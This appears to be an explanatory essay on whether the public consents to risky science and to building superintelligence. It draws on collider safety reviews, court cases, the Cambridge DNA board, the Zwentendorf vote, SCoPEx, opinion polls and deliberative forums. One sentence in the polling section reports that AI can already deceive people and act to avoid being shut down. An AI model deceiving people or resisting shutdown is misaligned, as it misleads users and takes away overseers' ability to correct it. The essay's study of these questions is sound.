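Kent objected most strongly to the way the laboratory set the acceptable risk. The physicists chosen by the director applied their own standards, which may not have matched those of the public or risk experts. After Kent criticised them, the four reviewers withdrew their reassuring remarks and wrote that they were not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable. But the government had already relied partly on the original version of their review when it approved the experiment. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get new approval, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original. He wanted governments to agree on risk limits in advance, and experts with no stake in an experiment to help judge whether it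 met them.

After RHIC started up in 2000, attention moved to CERN's much more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva. Johnson's earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), follows the argument about whether colliders could make black holes. In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers called a collider powerful enough to pose even a remote danger of this kind "a pipe dream". Two years later, other physicists calculated that if space had hidden extra dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second. CERN commissioned a new study, which concluded in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate almost immediately. Most physicists expected this, but nobody had ever observed a black hole evaporating.

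CERN's management then commissioned another review, and four of its five authors worked at CERN. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC research programmes. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the planet, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. So they also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole and still exist despite being hit by cosmic rays.

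This was a better argument than the earlier ones, and scientists ought to change their arguments when physics changes. But physicists had presented each version with the same confidence, and a non-physicist could not have known that the third would hold up when the first had not. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that John Ellis, first author of the 2008 review, told a magazine in 2010 that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion".

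Particle physicists also had reason to fear outside interference. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled an even larger collider in Texas after spending $2 billion on it, and many physicists lost their jobs. Both RHIC and the LHC ran for years without catastrophe.

### Sancho v. US Department of Energy

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which they feared might destroy the Earth. They argued that American agencies had helped to build it and so first had to study its environmental effects. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). The law required a study only for a "major Federal action", and she ruled that the American role didn't qualify, since the United States had paid about 9% of the construction cost ($531 million of $5.84 billion) and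 had no vote on CERN's council. She acknowledged that the debate concerned more than just physicists but thought it belonged in the political process, though American voters couldn't outvote CERN's members there either.

Wagner appealed and lost again, for a different reason. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that he lacked legal standing, the right to bring a case before a court. In the US, a plaintiff must show that he faces a real injury, that the defendant's conduct is causing it, and that a favourable ruling would probably remedy it. The judges held that Wagner's fear was speculative. They added that CERN, not the US government, controlled the collider. Because CERN had never properly become a party to the case, a win for Wagner would not have stopped the collisions. The ruling is not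 binding on later courts.

Legal standing differs from the moral standing that non-participants might claim over AI. Legal standing depends on whether a court can help this plaintiff against this defendant, while moral standing depends on what decision-makers owe to the people they affect. If CERN was exposing Wagner to a real risk, he had a moral claim to at least have his interests counted, even if a judge in Hawaii could do nothing for him. Conversely, a landowner may be able to sue over a small drop in her property's value without having any strong moral claim to decide what her neighbours build.

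The two kinds of standing can conflict. According to Tan, a law review editor, the US government argued that Sancho's injury wasn't personal to him, since the collider would have to destroy the whole world to harm him. The appeal judges didn't rely on this argument. It would make a threat to everybody harder to challenge than a threat to one street, even though the all-affected principle gives everybody under threat a claim.

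Someone suing an AI company might do better than Wagner. She could quote the company's own executives on the risk of catastrophe, and a US court could order an American company to stop. But a judge might still call the danger speculative, and a court in Hawaii would have no more power over a Chinese company than it had over CERN.

Johnson thinks the law leaves a gap here. American law makes it hard to sue federal agencies, and the main statute that allows people to sue them for injuries doesn't let a court order them to stop, only to pay compensation afterwards, which is no use against extinction. He also points out that federal regulators often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million risk of killing a single person, while agencies judge the danger of their own experiments. He would let judges hear plausible claims about catastrophic experiments. Judges' careers don't depend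 on the experiment, and they are used to comparing experts who disagree, although they know less physics than physicists and a few overcautious ones could block a good deal of harmless research.

### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some of them feared they might accidentally create a germ that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

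The biologists had shown unusual restraint by pausing before anyone was hurt or any government forced them to. But they had also decided among themselves when to start again. An activist group, Science for the People, sent the meeting an open letter accusing molecular biologists of taking over a decision that belonged partly to the public. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 for the safest experiments to P4 for the most dangerous.

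Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the research. The city council held two crowded hearings that summer. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* lists scientists on both sides, including the Harvard biologists Mark Ptashne, who supported the research, and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed it. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments and for a citizens' board to examine them.

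The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board. In a letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would turn into a contest for the neutral votes, and that a board of experts would hardly be impartial because the experts' disagreement had caused the dispute. He therefore picked residents from different parts of the city, including a nurse, a structural engineer and a businessman who had once been mayor. The city's health commissioner and a specialist in infectious diseases also served. The board could hire consultants and question the universities, but it could only give advice.

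Its members met twice a week for four months and ran their meetings like a jury, according to Cambridge Day, a local news site. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours. The members concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required.

On 7 February 1977 the council wrote most of their recommendations into law by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required P3 experiments to use bacteria weakened so that they were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, and banned experiments that needed more protection than this. Laboratories had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and monitor their workers for any organisms that escaped. A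 new city committee could inspect laboratories, and any that broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, even Vellucci, whose proposed ban had failed, voted for the ordinance.

Wald, one of the critics who lost, told The Harvard Crimson that the board had done an important job of educating itself and had "exercised sober judgement". His praise is better evidence that the process was fair than praise from the winning side would have been. Still, Cambridge Day reports that the scientists who favoured the research made the more polished case. Most of the existing data also supported them, so it's hard to tell how much the presentation affected the outcome.

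Some academics at the time worried that if residents could decide whether biologists worked with DNA, they might later claim a say over any research that upset them, including work in the social sciences. Cambridge avoided this mainly by considering only whether certain experiments might harm public health. The rules could also change. In 1980 the council revived the board to look at manufacturing with recombinant DNA (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The epidemics that critics feared from the Cambridge laboratories never came. But if a dangerous germ had escaped, it would have reached Boston, just across the river, where residents could not vote for the Cambridge council.

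### Zwentendorf

Austria built its first nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna, and then asked its citizens whether to switch it on. Both main parties originally supported the plant, but small local groups kept up a campaign of marches, letters and public meetings, and in 1977 the conservative People's Party withdrew its support. Haus der Geschichte Österreich's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* traces the idea of a referendum to the youth organisation of the governing Social Democrats, who still wanted the plant.

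Austrians voted on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant on 5 November 1978. Zwentendorf's *The year 1978* gives the result the interior minister announced that evening as 1,576,839 votes for the plant and 1,606,308 against, or 49.5% to 50.5%, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. Turnout was 64%, so about a third of the electorate voted against the plant.

Some of those votes were about Bruno Kreisky, the Social Democratic chancellor, rather than nuclear power. He had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. He stayed in office and won the next election.

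The vote was binding, and the following month parliament banned nuclear power. Kreisky and his successors kept looking for ways to start the plant until the Chernobyl disaster ended the discussion in 1986. Zwentendorf's *After the referendum* puts the total cost of the unused plant at 14 billion schillings, about €1 billion, or roughly €135 for each Austrian. The government could have saved much of this by holding the vote before it built the plant, but voters would then have known less about what they were voting on. Waiting until the plant was finished may also have put some pressure on them to approve it, though they narrowly rejected it.

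Refusing the plant carried risks too. Austria still needed electricity, and it built a coal-fired power station at nearby Dürnrohr. Air pollution from burning coal kills people. The vote also could not protect Austrians from other countries' reactors. Fallout from Chernobyl, about 1,000 kilometres away, reached Austria in 1986, eight years after the vote.

### SCoPEx

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was a Harvard project to study sunlight-reflecting particles for geoengineering. The researchers planned to eventually release at most about two kilograms of a substance such as chalk dust from a balloon. Their first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment, without releasing any particles.

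In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of northern Europe, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to object. Nobody had consulted the Saami, although the balloon would fly from their homeland. The groups also feared that the research might lead to large-scale use of such particles, which would affect the whole world, and that the hope of a technical fix might weaken efforts to cut emissions. At the end of March the Swedish Space Corporation, which was due to launch the balloon, called the flight off. Harvard's advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had talked to people in Sweden. The flight never happened, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

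Supporters of the experiment found this exasperating, since an ordinary passenger jet puts far more pollution into the air than the test would have. They had a good point about physical safety, but the Saami were mainly objecting to the direction of the research. Critics of AI companies make a similar distinction when they oppose the pursuit of superintelligence and not just the release of a particular model. The problem of getting the whole world's consent to geoengineering begins with the research, well before anyone changes the climate. The Saami's refusal also affected people who might want the research, such as farmers in countries that are becoming dangerously hot, and nobody had asked them either.

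### How the outsiders used their influence

Outsiders had very different powers in these cases:

| Case | People at risk | Who decided | What outsiders could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | Everyone | The project's leaders | Nothing, because it was secret | The test went ahead |
| RHIC and the LHC | Everyone, if the fears were right | The laboratories and their funders | Criticise or sue | Both colliders ran |
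| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | Residents, and others if a germ spread | The city council | Advise the council through a citizens' board | Research went ahead with more safeguards |
| Zwentendorf | People in Austria and nearby countries | Austrian voters | Vote | The plant never opened |
| SCoPEx | Almost nobody, from the test itself | The launch company | Object in public | The flight never took place |

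The Cambridge board is the best evidence that lay people can handle a technical dispute, but its few members each spent about 100 hours on the work. Most of the 3.2 million Austrians who cast a valid vote in the Zwentendorf referendum surely spent far less and relied on parties, newspapers and friends. That may be reasonable, since people choose a doctor in much the same way, but it makes the referendum weak evidence of how well voters can understand a technical dispute.

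The collider dispute suggests that lay people might be useful even when they cannot follow the science. A citizens' panel could not have checked a calculation about strange matter, but the Brookhaven reviewers' most striking mistake was to call a one-in-10,000 limit on the risk of destroying the Earth comfortable. Lay people could have asked how many deaths that might mean and whether anyone would accept the same odds from a factory.

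Giving outsiders a say led to a seven-month delay and new rules in Cambridge, but it stopped the projects in Austria and Sweden. One possible reason is that people are less inclined to reject a technology outright when they can ask for a safer version. The Cambridge board could propose conditions, such as weakened bacteria and inspections, whereas the Austrians could only vote yes or no. The Saami Council wasn't part of any process that could have negotiated changes, so its main option was to object. Another possible explanation is that Cambridge depended heavily on its universities, so its residents had more reason to keep the scientists happy.

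Harvard kept its DNA research in Cambridge despite the rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Town Gown Relations* notes that the university went on building its special laboratories. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The rules were mild, and the scientists wanted to stay near their colleagues and students. Stricter decisions elsewhere had more effect. Some of Zwentendorf's trained staff found jobs in the German nuclear industry. After Congress cancelled the Texas collider, the United States lost its lead in particle physics. In 2012, physicists at CERN found the Higgs boson, which had been one of the Texas machine's main targets.

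Work can also pass to less careful people. In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets announced that it had released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico, without the kind of outside review that Harvard had set up. In response, the Mexican government promised to ban such experiments. The start-up didn't take over Harvard's project, and its balloons were far too small to affect the climate, but the episode fits Bostrom's worry that a pause may hold back the most responsible developers first.

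### Why the comparison with AI is limited

A handful of cases can't show that one way of deciding is better than another, particularly when people remember them because they were unusual. Historians write about the Cambridge board partly because it worked well. A board that quarrelled for four months and then made a poor recommendation would probably have attracted less attention. Local opposition may also have stopped many useful technologies before anyone found out how useful they were.

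The cases that threatened everyone have a more serious bias. If the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would be alive to study it. Anyone who looks back will therefore find that no gamble insiders took with the whole world has killed everyone yet, however reckless the gamble was. The record is better evidence of how insiders reasoned than of how safe it is to trust them.

The risks were also much smaller or more local than the ones people fear from AI. An accident at Zwentendorf could have been terrible for Austria and its neighbours, but it wouldn't have ended humanity. The Manhattan Project and the colliders raised the possibility of extinction, but the physicists who ran them thought it was practically impossible. Some of the people building AI take that danger seriously. The 2% risk that Aaronson would accept is more than 6,000 times the limit that Compton reportedly set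 for Trinity. The physicists were right that a tiny risk was really zero, but that doesn't show that a committee of insiders could manage a risk of 2%.

The possible benefits of AI are larger too. Waiting five years for independent experts to check Brookhaven's work would have delayed discoveries about the early universe, whereas a five-year delay in building superintelligence could, if Bostrom is right, result in hundreds of millions of deaths that the technology could have prevented. None of these earlier projects offered a comparable benefit, so we can learn little from them about what outsiders would choose if refusing a gamble might lead to their own deaths.

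## Surveys: what the public says about building superintelligence

Pollsters have asked people who aren't building AI what they think about it. Most of the detailed surveys come from the United States, and they cover four questions that headlines often conflate: whether people worry about AI, whether they want rules for it, whether they want development to stop, and who they think should decide. A woman with cancer, for example, might worry a great deal about AI and still want companies to keep developing it in the hope of a treatment.

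### Worry and hope

According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of US adults are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% are very concerned. Asked which danger worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm autonomously. Much of the worry is therefore about misuse, which someone could want to prevent without opposing superintelligence.

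*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults from the same month. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. Some of those two-thirds may still doubt that AI will destroy humanity, and respondents may have interpreted "moderate" differently, for example as 2% or as 40%.

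Many of the same people are hopeful. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people online in March 2026 and found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, but 44% were optimistic about its future development, slightly more than the 41% who were pessimistic. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that only 17% of American adults expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years, yet 57% expected it to help medical research. This is roughly what Bostrom would predict, since he thinks the main reason to accept the danger is better medicine.

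### Rules for AI

Nearly everyone wants some regulation. Gallup found that 97% of Americans think AI safety and security should be subject to rules, although they disagree about who should write them: 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together, and 16% would let each company write its own. (People could choose more than one.)

We can't learn much from agreement this broad, because a rule is easy to support when the question mentions no downside. Quinnipiac's pollsters did mention one when they asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 86% said yes. But Amodei, whose company is trying to build superintelligence, also wants safety laws, so someone could say yes and still agree with the company.

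### Stopping or slowing down

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had reported that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 16% were unsure.

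People who say "too quickly" could want companies to wait six months or stop forever. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) has the most detailed evidence on this. The public affairs firm surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which was similar to common definitions of superintelligence, and were then asked how, if at all, anyone should develop it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said never and 34% said only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

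The institute added these together and reported that 64% opposed building superintelligence under current conditions. That is a fair summary, but it combines two groups that want different things. Those who said "never" would keep the ban even if researchers solved the safety problem, while the others would then allow superintelligence. A company that honestly expected to solve the safety problem could argue that 34% of the public provisionally supported it.

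Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, went further, saying in an institute press release that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted companies to build it as quickly as possible. That includes the 11% who were content to leave it to normal business processes, the 16% who gave ambiguous answers, and a few who were unsure. These people didn't ask for a race or for anyone to stop.

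A year later the same firm surveyed 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

Support for a halt depends heavily on what else people can choose:

| Poll | What people could choose | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
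| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause development, or continue because of the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until someone can evaluate safety, and slowing down | 30% |

These polls also differ in date, sample and wording, so the answer options may not explain the whole gap. But 47% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose the option to slow down, and many of them would presumably have supported a pause if that had been the only cautious answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concludes that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

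A specific bill can draw more support than a general pause. Common Dreams reports that the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and more than two-thirds supported it. The bill would ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules.

### Who should decide

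Bryson Gillette also asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. The top three answers were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, and the companies building the technology came fourth. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry may have ranked higher in the Fox News poll because scientists were not an option.

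Both pollsters asked people to choose between institutions, so neither result shows how many people want a vote themselves. Someone who trusts scientists to judge whether a system is safe may still want the public to decide how much risk is acceptable. The polls give clearer evidence of distrust. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in AP-NORC's, 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI well. A truck driver from Minnesota who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). He may want more influence or may be resigned, and none of these polls would distinguish the two.

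### The public and AI researchers

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The two groups agreed much more about regulation. More than half of each worried that the government would do too little, and more than half of each wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

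Optimistic experts can still see a risk of disaster. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. That is more than twice the risk that Aaronson would accept, but the researchers were divided over whether progress should be faster or slower. Their answers are three years old, which is a long time in this field.

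The public and researchers seem to disagree more about the benefits of superintelligence, and who will receive them, than about the danger. So a company can't attribute public caution only to people knowing less about the danger than researchers do.

### How bad people think extinction would be

One of Bostrom's defenders cited a survey in which people didn't rate extinction as uniquely bad. In the best-known research on this, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The psychologists then asked which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and everyone dead.

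The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised a similar comparison, thought the second difference was much greater, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would end the whole human future. In the basic version of the experiment, only about a quarter of people agreed with him. Most seem to have thought mainly about the number of deaths, and the first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second.

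The answers changed a good deal with how extinction was described. Nearly half found it uniquely bad if it came through mass sterilisation, with nobody dying early. About three-quarters did if survival would lead to an extremely good future. So the study doesn't show that people are indifferent to later generations, and it gives Bostrom only limited support for setting them aside. It also creates a difficulty for companies that promise a wonderful future, because people who believe the promise may think extinction a greater loss, particularly if humanity could reach much the same future by a slower route.

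Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed about 2,100 people in the United States and China for *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2023). The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but people thought it would have to be about 30% for prevention to become society's highest priority. They wanted much more spent on prevention, but saw it as one of several important problems. These views differ considerably from Häggström's guess that people would swear at anyone who offered them a 1% risk, though participants were ranking public priorities, not being asked to accept a gamble.

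### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually gloomy about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 39% of people in the United States said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 83% in China. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, which probably raised the figure but is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Pew surveyed 25 countries, though not China, for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). It found that 89% of Indians trusted their government to regulate AI, compared with 44% of Americans. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI. Many of the people with the least influence over superintelligence have therefore barely heard of AI, so a poll asking for their views on superintelligence would mostly record first impressions.

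Liking today's AI products isn't the same as supporting superintelligence either. For a more direct measure, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, another campaign group, and 60% favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. It would be rash to assume that people in China or India would say the same, or the opposite.

### Wording, sponsors and knowledge

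Pollsters report a margin of error, which covers only chance differences between the people they happened to reach and everybody else. For a simple random sample of 2,000 people it is at most:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The difference between 64% and 30% support for a halt is 15 times the margin of sampling error, so the choice of question can affect the result far more than chance differences in who is surveyed.

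Some survey questions lead people toward an answer. The Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), conducted for the campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, and gave the development of nuclear weapons and the blackmail of users as examples. Only 63% said yes, which is surprisingly low given those examples. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked likely voters to agree or disagree with statements, and 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, so this format probably inflates support.

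Respondents to Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey rated several policies separately. Heavy regulation was the most popular policy among people who work in AI, but 52% of them supported unrestricted development. Since both policies had majority support in this group, some of these respondents must have supported both.

A sponsor's involvement is a reason to read the question carefully, but the answers can still be informative. Bryson Gillette told its respondents about both benefits and dangers. 58% called an end to disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66% called potential extinction a good reason not to. At least 24% must therefore have accepted both reasons, but Bryson Gillette didn't ask them which was stronger.

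A better poll would state the probabilities of both the harm and the benefits, for example a 2% chance that everyone dies and a 98% chance of a cure for most diseases. The answers might still depend on the phrasing. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200 of them, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72% chose the certain programme. When other people were told that 400 would die under that programme, only 22% chose it, although the outcome was the same.

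Most people also know little about advanced AI, but it is hard to say how learning more would change their views. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% thought nobody should build superhuman AI, at least until it was safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who had read alarming news about AI would have scored better. When the firm instead asked people to rate their own knowledge, self-described experts were among the most likely to support unrestricted development.

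These polls also don't show how much people care. Mousicos suggested that fear of AI might sway the midterm elections in November 2026, but someone who opposes superintelligence may still choose a candidate because of rent or healthcare. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, so even a voter who cared only about AI had no obvious party to choose. If AI has little effect on an election, it could be because voters don't care much about it, or because neither party has offered them what they want.

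The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that the share of Americans against a new data centre in their area rose from 49% to 61% within a few months of 2026, while views on regulation hardly changed. A person may object to a data centre because of noise or electricity bills, without thinking about superintelligence.

### Using AI while opposing it

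Americans are using AI more even as they become warier of it. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, and daily users rose from 14% to 21%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about a quarter of adults used chatbots every day by early 2026. Yet Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI that year.

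One reading is that people's behaviour is a better guide to what they want than their survey answers. People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up, whereas those who use a chatbot every day have shown that they value it. Similarly, many people complain about supermarkets but shop in them every week. On this reading, much of the opposition would disappear if it required a sacrifice, and the argument that use amounts to consent would be stronger than its critics allow.

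The other reading is that people are judging two different things. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Utah science teacher who uses AI to create assignments and wants the government to regulate it. This is no more inconsistent than a driver wanting speed limits. People may also use AI because their employers expect them to.

Bryson Gillette found that daily AI users were more willing than most people to support unrestricted development, with 39% in favour, but the three policies they supported most were all forms of regulation. Their greater support for unrestricted development may arise because using AI makes people like it, or because people who already like it use it more. On balance the second reading fits better, since hardly any of these polls asked people whether they wanted to give up the AI they already have.

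### Opinions and consent

Answering even a perfect poll wouldn't amount to giving or withholding consent. Survey respondents know that probably nothing will happen as a result of their answers, so they have little reason to think hard or ask what else is possible, whereas a patient who signs a consent form knows that the surgeon will act on it. Respondents are also giving their views of AI in general, but consent has to be to something specific, such as one company's plan to train one system under stated safeguards.

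People may also care about more than the results pollsters and planners usually ask about. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that most people would want a human involved in reading their medical scans even if AI were proven more accurate. A similar wish to keep humans in charge may explain some of the opposition to superintelligence.

Polls are more useful for challenging a company that presumes consent, as a surgeon may with an unconscious patient. A survey in which 58% of voters oppose building superintelligence is much weaker than a signed card refusing treatment, because it doesn't record anyone's considered decision. But it is still good evidence that a company can't assume nearly everyone would say yes. If 58% had been in favour instead, the survey would have suggested that the company could win a vote, but no vote would have taken place.

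## Experiments in public deliberation about AI

Unlike pollsters, organisers of public deliberation give people hours or days to study a subject and argue about it before they answer. If people still opposed superintelligence after that, a company could not easily dismiss their opposition as a first impression. Companies, universities and governments have run many such exercises on AI since 2023, but nearly all have been about how AI should behave or how people should use it, rather than whether anyone should build more powerful systems.

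### How deliberation works

In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected members of the public study an issue and write recommendations. In a deliberative poll, a similar group studies an issue and then answers a survey.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how members were chosen for an assembly that a university in Lausanne held in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who replied, 177, or 2.5% of those invited, were willing to attend for four days. These volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers therefore drew the 40 members by a lottery weighted towards under-represented groups. Graduates made up 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the assembly.

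A weighted lottery can't correct for everything, since people who give up two weekends to discuss AI probably care about it more than their neighbours do. A group of 40 can also miss a small minority completely. Suppose 2% of adults are terminally ill, and so have the most to gain from an early launch of superintelligence. The chance that none of them is in the assembly is:

0.98<sup>40</sup> ≈ 45%

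Members then read briefing materials, question experts and talk in small groups. Whoever writes the briefing has a lot of influence, so careful organisers ask outsiders with different views to check it.

Deliberative pollsters ask the same questions before and after the discussion. Because the news may change people's minds in the meantime, the better studies also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. If support for banning superintelligence rose from 40% to 55% among participants, and from 40% to 45% in the control group, deliberation would probably explain about ten of the 15 points. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes using control groups in October 2025, when the lab consulted 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado about Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms. With 52 people, the margin of error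 on any one percentage is about 14 points, so the Colorado figures can reveal only large differences.

### What the companies asked

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. OpenAI suggested questions such as whether a chatbot should give medical advice, and whether an image generator should vary the person's appearance when asked for a picture of "a CEO". Teams could write their own questions, but OpenAI limited the programme to how models behave, because it could then test the public's recommendations on real models.

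OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports what the teams it funded learned. One team produced chatbot guidelines, including some on vaccines, that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported. But many teams found that people's opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that participants recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, and most had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. Leaving those people out would matter even more in a consultation about superintelligence, which would affect them too.

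OpenAI then announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, is unimpressed by what followed. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), she argues that the programme never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done.

Anthropic trains its models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles and judge one another's proposals. Staff merged duplicates, changed some of the wording and trained a research model on the result. According to Landemore, this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one of the public's principles to train a model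 that it released.

The public had less influence on the next version. Landemore writes that a small internal team wrote the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts. Anthropic had also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users what they hoped AI would do for them, but the users didn't discuss anything with one another, and people who avoid Claude weren't asked why.

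Meta has held forums on AI with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, found that people who had not used chatbots were more cautious about them than users were, and that the gap narrowed after deliberation. Non-users may have learned that chatbots were more useful than they had thought. It is also possible that a forum run with an AI company made chatbots sound better than they are. A second forum on AI, in October 2024, considered how AI agents should treat their users, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. (An agent is an AI system that plans and acts for someone, for example by booking a flight.)

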